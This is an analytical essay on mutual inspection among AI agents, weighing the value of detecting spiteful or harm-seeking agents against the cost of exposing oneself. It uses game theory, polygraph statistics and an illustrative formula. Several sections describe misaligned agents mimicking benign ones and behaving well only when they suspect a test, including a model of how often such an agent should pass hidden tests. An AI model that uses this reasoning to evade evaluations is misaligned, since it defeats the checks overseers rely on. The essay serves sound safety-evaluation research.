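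Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, and Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, worked out when evolution favours visible spite in a less extreme game. Two players choose how hard to press, x and y, and the first player's payoff is

x(M − x − by),

where M measures how much there is to gain. If b is positive, each player's effort hurts the other, as when two firms supply the same market. Possajennikov, extending earlier work, found that spite of a particular strength is then stable:

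α = b/(2 + b).

Heifetz and colleagues proved that when b is between 0 and 0.4, a population that starts with every degree of altruism and spite converges on this value. At b = 0.3, α is about 0.13.

Spite spreads in this game because a slightly spiteful player presses only a little harder than is best for it, which barely lowers its payoff. The other player sees the spite and eases off, which raises the spiteful player's payoff by more. Stronger spite lowers the payoff too much, so the population settles on a mild form. Once everyone is mildly spiteful, the advantages cancel out, and with b at 0.3, each player earns about 0.6% less than if nobody were spiteful.

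If b is negative, so that each player's effort helps the other, the same process produces altruism. Visibility therefore favours spite in games where pressing harder makes the other side ease off, but not in every game. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests removing Chicken-like environments from AI training. Heifetz and colleagues also considered a version in which players observe each other's dispositions only some of the time. The disposition that evolved became weaker as observation became rarer, and disappeared only when there was none. They studied overoptimism instead of spite, but in both cases a disposition benefits its holder by changing how others respond.

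The mild spite in these models is far weaker than that of the agents a target should fear most. An agent with α = 0.13 would not always dare in the game of Chicken above, and it would accept most ordinary bargains.

First strikes and extortion seem to be dangers in different situations. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that aggression provokes aggression when conflict does little harm to those fighting and the first mover has a large advantage. A target that responds harshly to a flag in that situation risks a first strike. Otherwise, aggression tends to make the other side back down, so a target that always gives way invites extortion. If AI agents can attack one another without warning and with little loss to themselves, the situation that favors first strikes may be the more common one, but nobody has the evidence to say so with confidence.

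A clean result can be dangerous too. Baliga and Sjöström's 2011 paper describes a small country facing a major power that might be fearful or greedy. A fearful power attacks if it thinks the country probably has weapons of mass destruction, and a greedy one attacks if it thinks the country probably doesn't. Say the fearful power attacks when the probability is above 60% and the greedy one when it is below 30%. At 45%, neither attacks. If compulsory inspection then settles the question, either answer will make one of them attack. By analogy, proof that an agent is spiteful might lead fearful neighbours to attack it first, and proof that it is harmless might lead others to exploit it. However, *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) finds that although refusing inspection can reduce a country's need to arm, the hidden information can lead to harmful mistakes.

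### Acting on a motive before any harm

An agent that fails a test for spite may never have hurt anyone. Criminal law generally punishes people for what they do, not for what they want, and some of the reasons apply here. Having a motive doesn't mean acting on it. A spiteful agent may keep a fair deal forever, and a vengeful one may never meet anyone it wants to punish. Neither chose the training that gave it its motive. An agent that will be treated as an enemy however it behaves has less reason to behave well. Whoever defines spite also gains power over everyone the test covers, so a majority that was merely hostile to outsiders could use the test as an excuse to act against them.

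Rousseau, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, thought that many offensive wars were "unjust precautions" by people protecting their own possessions. Attacking an agent because of a single flag would usually be an unjust precaution too. In the example at the start of this section, 49 of the 67 agents that the target destroyed would have been benign, and destroying them would also have harmed the people who relied on them.

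Restricting a flagged agent before it has done harm can be justified as self-protection rather than punishment. People refuse to do business with those they distrust without first proving a crime, and quarantine restricts people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent's first harmful act could be devastating, a rule that makes the target wait for that act doesn't protect the target from it. An accurate inspection would also detect a lasting preference rather than a passing angry thought, and that preference would be likely to affect what the agent does when it gets an opportunity.

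This reply is convincing for exclusion, because exclusion takes little from a benign agent and the target can reverse it. It is weaker for containment, because quarantine usually ends but an agent could remain under suspicion indefinitely. A target that contains an agent therefore owes it at least regular retests. When most flags are wrong, the reply hardly supports pre-emption. Baliga and Sjöström quote Hobbes's rule to seek peace as long as there is hope of obtaining it and otherwise to use the advantages of war. There is hope of a deal with most spiteful agents, so to justify pre-emption under this rule, the target would have to know that it was facing one of the exceptions.

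Evidence of an agent's motive can also help the target interpret its conduct. Suppose a flagged agent starts probing the target's defences in a way that is 20 times as likely from a harm-seeker as from a benign agent. The probability that it is a harm-seeker rises from 27% to 88%, about where pre-emption became the best response in the table. For an agent that had passed the test, the same conduct would raise the probability only to 4%. With the flagged agent, the target would be responding to an act as well as a motive, and could justify a much stronger response than the flag alone would support.

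A target that wanted flagged agents to suffer would itself be a harm-seeker, and a mutual inspection should flag it too.

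## When detection is worth the exposure

In the last section's example, excluding a harm-seeker reduced the target's loss by 80, on a scale where an attack causes a loss of 100. But if the inspection was mutual, the harm-seeker has also read the target, and so has every benign agent the target inspected before finding the harm-seeker. Inspection is worthwhile only if the attacks it prevents would have done more damage than this exposure does.

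### What one inspection is worth

The formula below is an illustration devised for this question, not a published result. It gives the average value to a target of one mutual inspection, compared with trusting every agent without inspecting it:

V = π[s(B − E_d) − (1 − s)E_m] − (1 − π)[fC + E_0].

π is the base rate of harm-seekers, s is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. B is the loss the target avoids by excluding a harm-seeker, and C is what it loses by excluding a benign agent. The losses from exposure are E_d for a harm-seeker the test catches, E_m for one it misses, and E_0 for a benign agent. A missed harm-seeker would have attacked anyway, so E_m counts only the extra damage it can do because it has read the target. E_0 is above zero because a benign agent may use what it learns to bargain harder, or may let someone steal that information.

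This example uses a base rate of 2%, a false-alarm rate of 5%, B = 80, C = 2, E_d = 10, E_m = 30 and E_0 = 0.5. These numbers are invented, like those in the last section.

| Case | Hit rate | Exposure costs | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate test | 90% | Full | +0.61 |
| Mimicry | 30% | Full | −0.59 |
| Mimicry, verdict-only inspection | 30% | One-tenth | +0.29 |

In 1,000 meetings, the accurate test catches 18 of the 20 harm-seekers. Each catch is worth 80, minus the 10 lost to exposure, for a total gain of 1,260. The two harm-seekers it misses each do 30 more damage, for a loss of 60. With each of the 980 benign agents, the target loses 0.5 through exposure and an average of 0.1 through false alarms, or 588 in all. The net gain is 612.

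If mimicry cuts the hit rate to 30%, the test catches six harm-seekers and misses 14. The gain of 420 from those caught cancels the loss of 420 from those missed, so the net result is the loss of 588 on benign agents. Verdict-only inspection makes the result positive again without catching any more harm-seekers, because the target reveals much less.

V is zero when the hit rate is

s = [E_m + (fC + E_0)(1 − π)/π] / (B − E_d + E_m),

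which is about 59% with full exposure and 13% with one-tenth of it.

Even a small exposure to benign agents matters, because nearly every agent that reads the target is benign. In the first case, raising E_0 by one point lowers V by 0.98, while raising E_d by one point lowers it by only 0.018. A target should therefore worry more about small, routine leaks to ordinary partners and rivals than about what a captured harm-seeker knows.

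The formula assumes that the target would otherwise trust everyone. With these payoffs, a target that could not inspect would do better to exclude everyone once the base rate passed 2.4%. Mutual inspection with a 90% hit rate beats both trusting everyone and excluding everyone only when the base rate is between about 1% and 6.5%. Below that range, harm-seeking agents are too rare to justify the exposure, and above it the target does better to exclude everyone and reveal nothing.

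### When the other side responds to inspection

The formula needs an important correction because, in published models of costly inspection, the base rate may depend on the inspection. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each, and if it defects, she loses the $100,000. She can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

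Alice wouldn't keep simulating every time. Once the company always cooperated, she would skip the simulation to save $7,000, just as honest agents stop checking when mimics are rare, and the company would start cheating. In the equilibrium where they do business, the company defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. She expects to gain $16,250 whether or not she simulates in a given deal, so a single simulation is worth exactly what she pays for it. But without the option to simulate, she would make no deal and gain nothing. V can therefore be zero for each inspection even when the ability to inspect is very valuable.

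Exposure would do more harm here than the formula implies. If simulating the AI also exposed Alice to a loss of $7,000, the company would defect 14% of the time and her expected gain would fall to $7,500. At a total cost of $20,000, she would gain nothing. This analysis applies to opportunists who choose whether to cheat, not to harm-seekers that arise by accident in training.

Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case that supports the sceptics. Two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, but the first must then protect its share with a password. If the second could cheaply simulate the first's choice of password, it would steal the money, so the first would refuse the project. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation.

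An inspector who reads an agent's weights may learn only how likely it is to attack, not whether it will attack this time. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that this can make inspection useless. In their example, Alice decides whether to trust a robot that Bob chooses. She earns $20,000 if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, and inspecting it first costs $2,000. Bob can choose a robot that cooperates just over 83% of the time, so that Alice's expected profit from trusting it is positive but smaller than the $2,000 inspection fee. She therefore has no reason to inspect, and without inspection she won't trust the robot.

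A middle option can restore Bob's incentive to supply a more reliable robot. If Alice can secretly give the robot only partial trust, earning $10,000 when it cooperates and losing $25,000 when it defects, she will do so unless it cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to meet that threshold. A target that can offer several levels of access can therefore get more from the same inspection than one that can only admit or exclude. But a harm-seeker might not value the extra trade enough to change its behavior.

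### What determines the hit rate

The target can choose its hit rate to some extent by changing how much evidence it requires before it flags an agent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees, assuming a test more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be. If little evidence is required to fail someone, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail. Requiring more evidence reduces the number of loyal employees who fail to 39, but then only 2 spies fail.

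With the payoffs used above and no exposure, the suspicious setting is worth −0.26 per person and the friendly one +0.01. With full exposure, both are clearly negative. If 2% of employees were spies, then even with full exposure the suspicious setting would be worth +0.20, and the friendly one −0.70. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per detected spy far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of setting does.

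The formula also needs the hit rate against an agent that is trying to pass, because a hit rate measured on agents that are not adapting to the test would be too high. *Inspection and crime prevention*, a 2013 paper on inspection games, describes how Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir handle this. Their inspector fixes a false-alarm rate, finds the test that does best at that rate against the violation that is hardest to detect, and then decides which false-alarm rate is best.

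Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model such an agent. It gains R by misbehaving once someone deploys it, and loses 1 if it has to behave well. If it can recognise the tests, it behaves well in all of them and they are worthless. But the tester may be able to erase its memory between tests and make them look like the real task. The agent must then behave well with the same probability γ every time. If the tester deploys it only after it passes N tests, its expected payoff is

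γ^N[(1 − γ)R − γ],

which is highest when γ = NR/[(N + 1)(R + 1)].

With R = 9, the agent passes a single hidden test 45% of the time but passes ten in a row only 13% of the time, a hit rate of 87%. An agent that would give up almost anything for one attack is harder to catch. As R grows without limit, the hit rate stays below 63% however many tests there are, which is barely above the break-even rate in the first example. But to pass ten tests, such an agent has to behave so well that it would misbehave in the real task only one time in 11. That is less reassuring if deployment gives it many opportunities.

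Chen and colleagues find that running enough tests can screen out misaligned agents even when the agents get partial clues about whether a task is real. Making the tests realistic enough is difficult, since current models often suspect that a task is a test.

African cuckoos lay eggs that almost perfectly mimic those of fork-tailed drongos, but the study *When perfection isn't enough* found that the drongos' defence is still highly effective. Drongo eggs vary so much that a cuckoo egg can look like a typical drongo egg and still not match the others in the nest. Similarly, targets might catch an agent that mimics benign agents in general if they use different private tests or compare the agent with its own past record.

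### What the formula leaves out

Some harm-seekers may decline inspection. An inspection policy is more valuable if the target excludes every agent that refuses, because this stops those harm-seekers without exposing the target to them, and less valuable if the target deals with them anyway. But a harm-seeker that will be excluded whether it refuses or fails has little reason to refuse, because inspection gives it a chance to pass and to observe the target. Harm-seekers will therefore refuse most often when failing has worse consequences, such as containment, than refusing. The unravelling argument has the same weakness if agents can accept inspection and hope to pass.

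Deterrence makes inspection more valuable. If the prospect of failing inspections led developers to train more carefully and halved the base rate to 1%, V at a 90% hit rate would fall almost to zero. But the target would also face half as many attacks, so the policy as a whole would be worth about 1.0 per meeting. Even a test with a 30% hit rate would be worth about 0.4 if it had this effect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) suggests that the target need not inspect everyone to deter violations. In its model, an inspector that can commit to a random schedule deters all violations as long as it has inspections left. Developers might be deterred in this way, even if harm-seekers can't be.

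Sharing warnings also strengthens the case for inspection. With a 30% hit rate, knowing the result is worth 0.38 to each target that might meet the agent, while obtaining it by mutual inspection causes a loss of 0.97 through exposure. The total benefit exceeds this loss once three targets share the result.

However, only one target needs to inspect, and each would prefer that another do it. This is a volunteer's dilemma. Guppies face a similar problem when one of them leaves the shoal to examine a predator, taking the risk while the whole group learns from what it finds. With a 90% hit rate, and each target choosing independently at random in equilibrium, there is a 30% chance that neither of two targets inspects and a 51% chance that none of ten does. Real groups may do better. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* reports the opposite effect of group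 size.

Targets could also pay the one that inspects. *TRIDEnT* (2019), a design for sharing security alerts, models a similar arrangement in which defenders sell one another information about recent attacks. But if the targets all rely on one result, a disguise that fools the inspector fools them all, a weakness the drongos avoid through variety.

Overconfidence in a test reduces the value of inspection. A clean result from a test with a 30% hit rate should lower the target's estimate of the probability that an agent is a harm-seeker from 2% to about 1.5%. A target that wrongly believed the hit rate was 90% would lower it to 0.2% and might relax its other defences. The National Research Council warned of this danger with polygraphs. With a 70% hit rate, V is +0.21, but it falls to zero if relaxing other defences adds about 35 to the damage each missed harm-seeker does. A target that knows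 how accurate its test is can benefit from a clean result, because it can safely spend less on guarding against agents that pass.

The formula also treats each exposure as a separate loss, though a target can't take back what it has revealed. At a base rate of 2%, a target that carries out 50 mutual inspections has a 64% chance of being read by at least one harm-seeker, even if its test never misses. This counts against inspecting early with poor tools, since a target that waits may have a better test or filter. But once a secret is out, revealing it again does less harm.

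### One-sided, staged and third-party inspection

If the target could inspect other agents without letting them inspect it, all three losses from exposure would disappear. V would be +1.34 at a 90% hit rate and +0.38 at 30%, and the break-even hit rate would be only 6%. Some benign agents would refuse these terms and leave. At a 90% hit rate, one-sided inspection would still be better than mutual inspection if fewer than about 39% of benign agents left and harm-seekers kept coming.

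A target that has already published its weights is in a similar position, because mutual inspection reveals little more about it. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that inspections threaten a country less if it has a free press and the sites visited belong to civilian firms, since outsiders already know much of what inspectors would find.

Extra information can hurt a player, but only if the opponent knows the player has it, according to a proof cited in *Cognitive Empathy in Conflict Situations* (Gauer and Kuzmics, 2017). In the game of Chicken, for example, a spiteful agent benefits when its target is known to have read its preferences. The paper itself studies games in which each side wants to be unpredictable. It finds that players secretly learn each other's preferences only some of the time, even when learning is almost free. If both always did so, each would randomise in a way that left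 the other indifferent between its options, so the knowledge would be useless.

A target can inspect in stages, starting with a test that reveals little. A first stage with one-tenth of the usual exposure, a 60% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would be worth +0.78, more than the full inspection with a 90% hit rate. Only 0.85% of the agents that passed would be harm-seekers. Full inspection becomes worthwhile at about 1%, so the target should stop after the first stage. If the first stage caught only 30% of harm-seekers, they would make up about 1.5% of the agents that passed, and it would be worth inspecting those agents fully.

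The National Research Council notes that doctors often follow a positive screening result with a more accurate and more invasive test. A target that used mutual inspection this way on flagged agents would expose itself to the agents most likely to be harm-seekers. After the better first stage, a flagged agent has about a 20% chance of being a harm-seeker. Excluding it immediately is then better than inspecting it fully unless the loss from excluding a benign agent is above about 5.7. In these examples, that loss is 2.

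Whether to inspect many agents lightly or a few deeply depends on how the chance of detection changes with effort. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir found that an inspector should spread its effort across subjects when each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the last, and concentrate it on one randomly chosen subject when each extra unit adds more. If signs of spite appear only under deep inspection, a target might do best to choose a few agents unpredictably and examine them thoroughly.

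A third party could examine both sides and issue each a signed certificate. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) recommends this for networks of AI agents, because one careful evaluation can then serve many users. It adds that a certificate separates good agents from bad ones only if it is harder for bad agents to earn. *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net* (Güth and Kliemt, 2004) argues that trustworthiness can survive online only if others can detect it, which creates a role for a paid service that tracks conduct.

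The target then has to trust the third party. At a 90% hit rate, and ignoring fees, this arrangement beats mutual inspection if each examination has less than a 2.4% chance of leaking the target's secrets to a harm-seeker that could use them to do 30 more damage. If one certificate covers ten partners, that threshold rises to about 24%. But an evaluator that holds many agents' secrets is attractive to attackers, and a single breach could expose all of them.

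### What would make each view right

Each of the four views is correct for some input values. Each threshold below is for one input, with the others set to their values in the first example unless the table gives different values.

| View | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Inspection lets targets identify and isolate harm-seekers | The hit rate is above 59% |
| Exposure costs the target more than detection is worth | E_0 is above 1.3, even if the test never misses |
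| Harm-seekers will pass as benign | Mimicry keeps the hit rate below 59%; below 30%, mutual inspection loses at any base rate |
| Reporting only a verdict keeps most of the benefit | At a 30% hit rate, it removes at least 61% of the exposure |

These views are compatible. In the third worked case, harm-seekers usually pass as benign and full inspection does more harm than good, but verdict-only inspection is still worthwhile.

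A filter may also reduce the hit rate, because the inspector sees less. At one-tenth of the exposure, verdict-only inspection needs a hit rate of only 50% to match full inspection at 90%. The experiments on planted traits give some reason to think it could stay accurate enough, since good questioning usually found more than tools that read a model's internals. The success rates are less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, the investigator's average was below 59% even on the easiest group of models, though success in that study was not the same as correctly flagging spite.

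Even less is known about the losses from exposure, but researchers could estimate them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) does this for attacks that fool a model with altered inputs. It compares a game in which attacker and defender choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first. The difference in the defender's payoff is how much security the defender loses through transparency. In a similar experiment, two open-weight models could bargain, and in some trials one could run copies of the other beforehand. The copied model's average loss in those trials, relative to the rest, would be an estimate of E_0.
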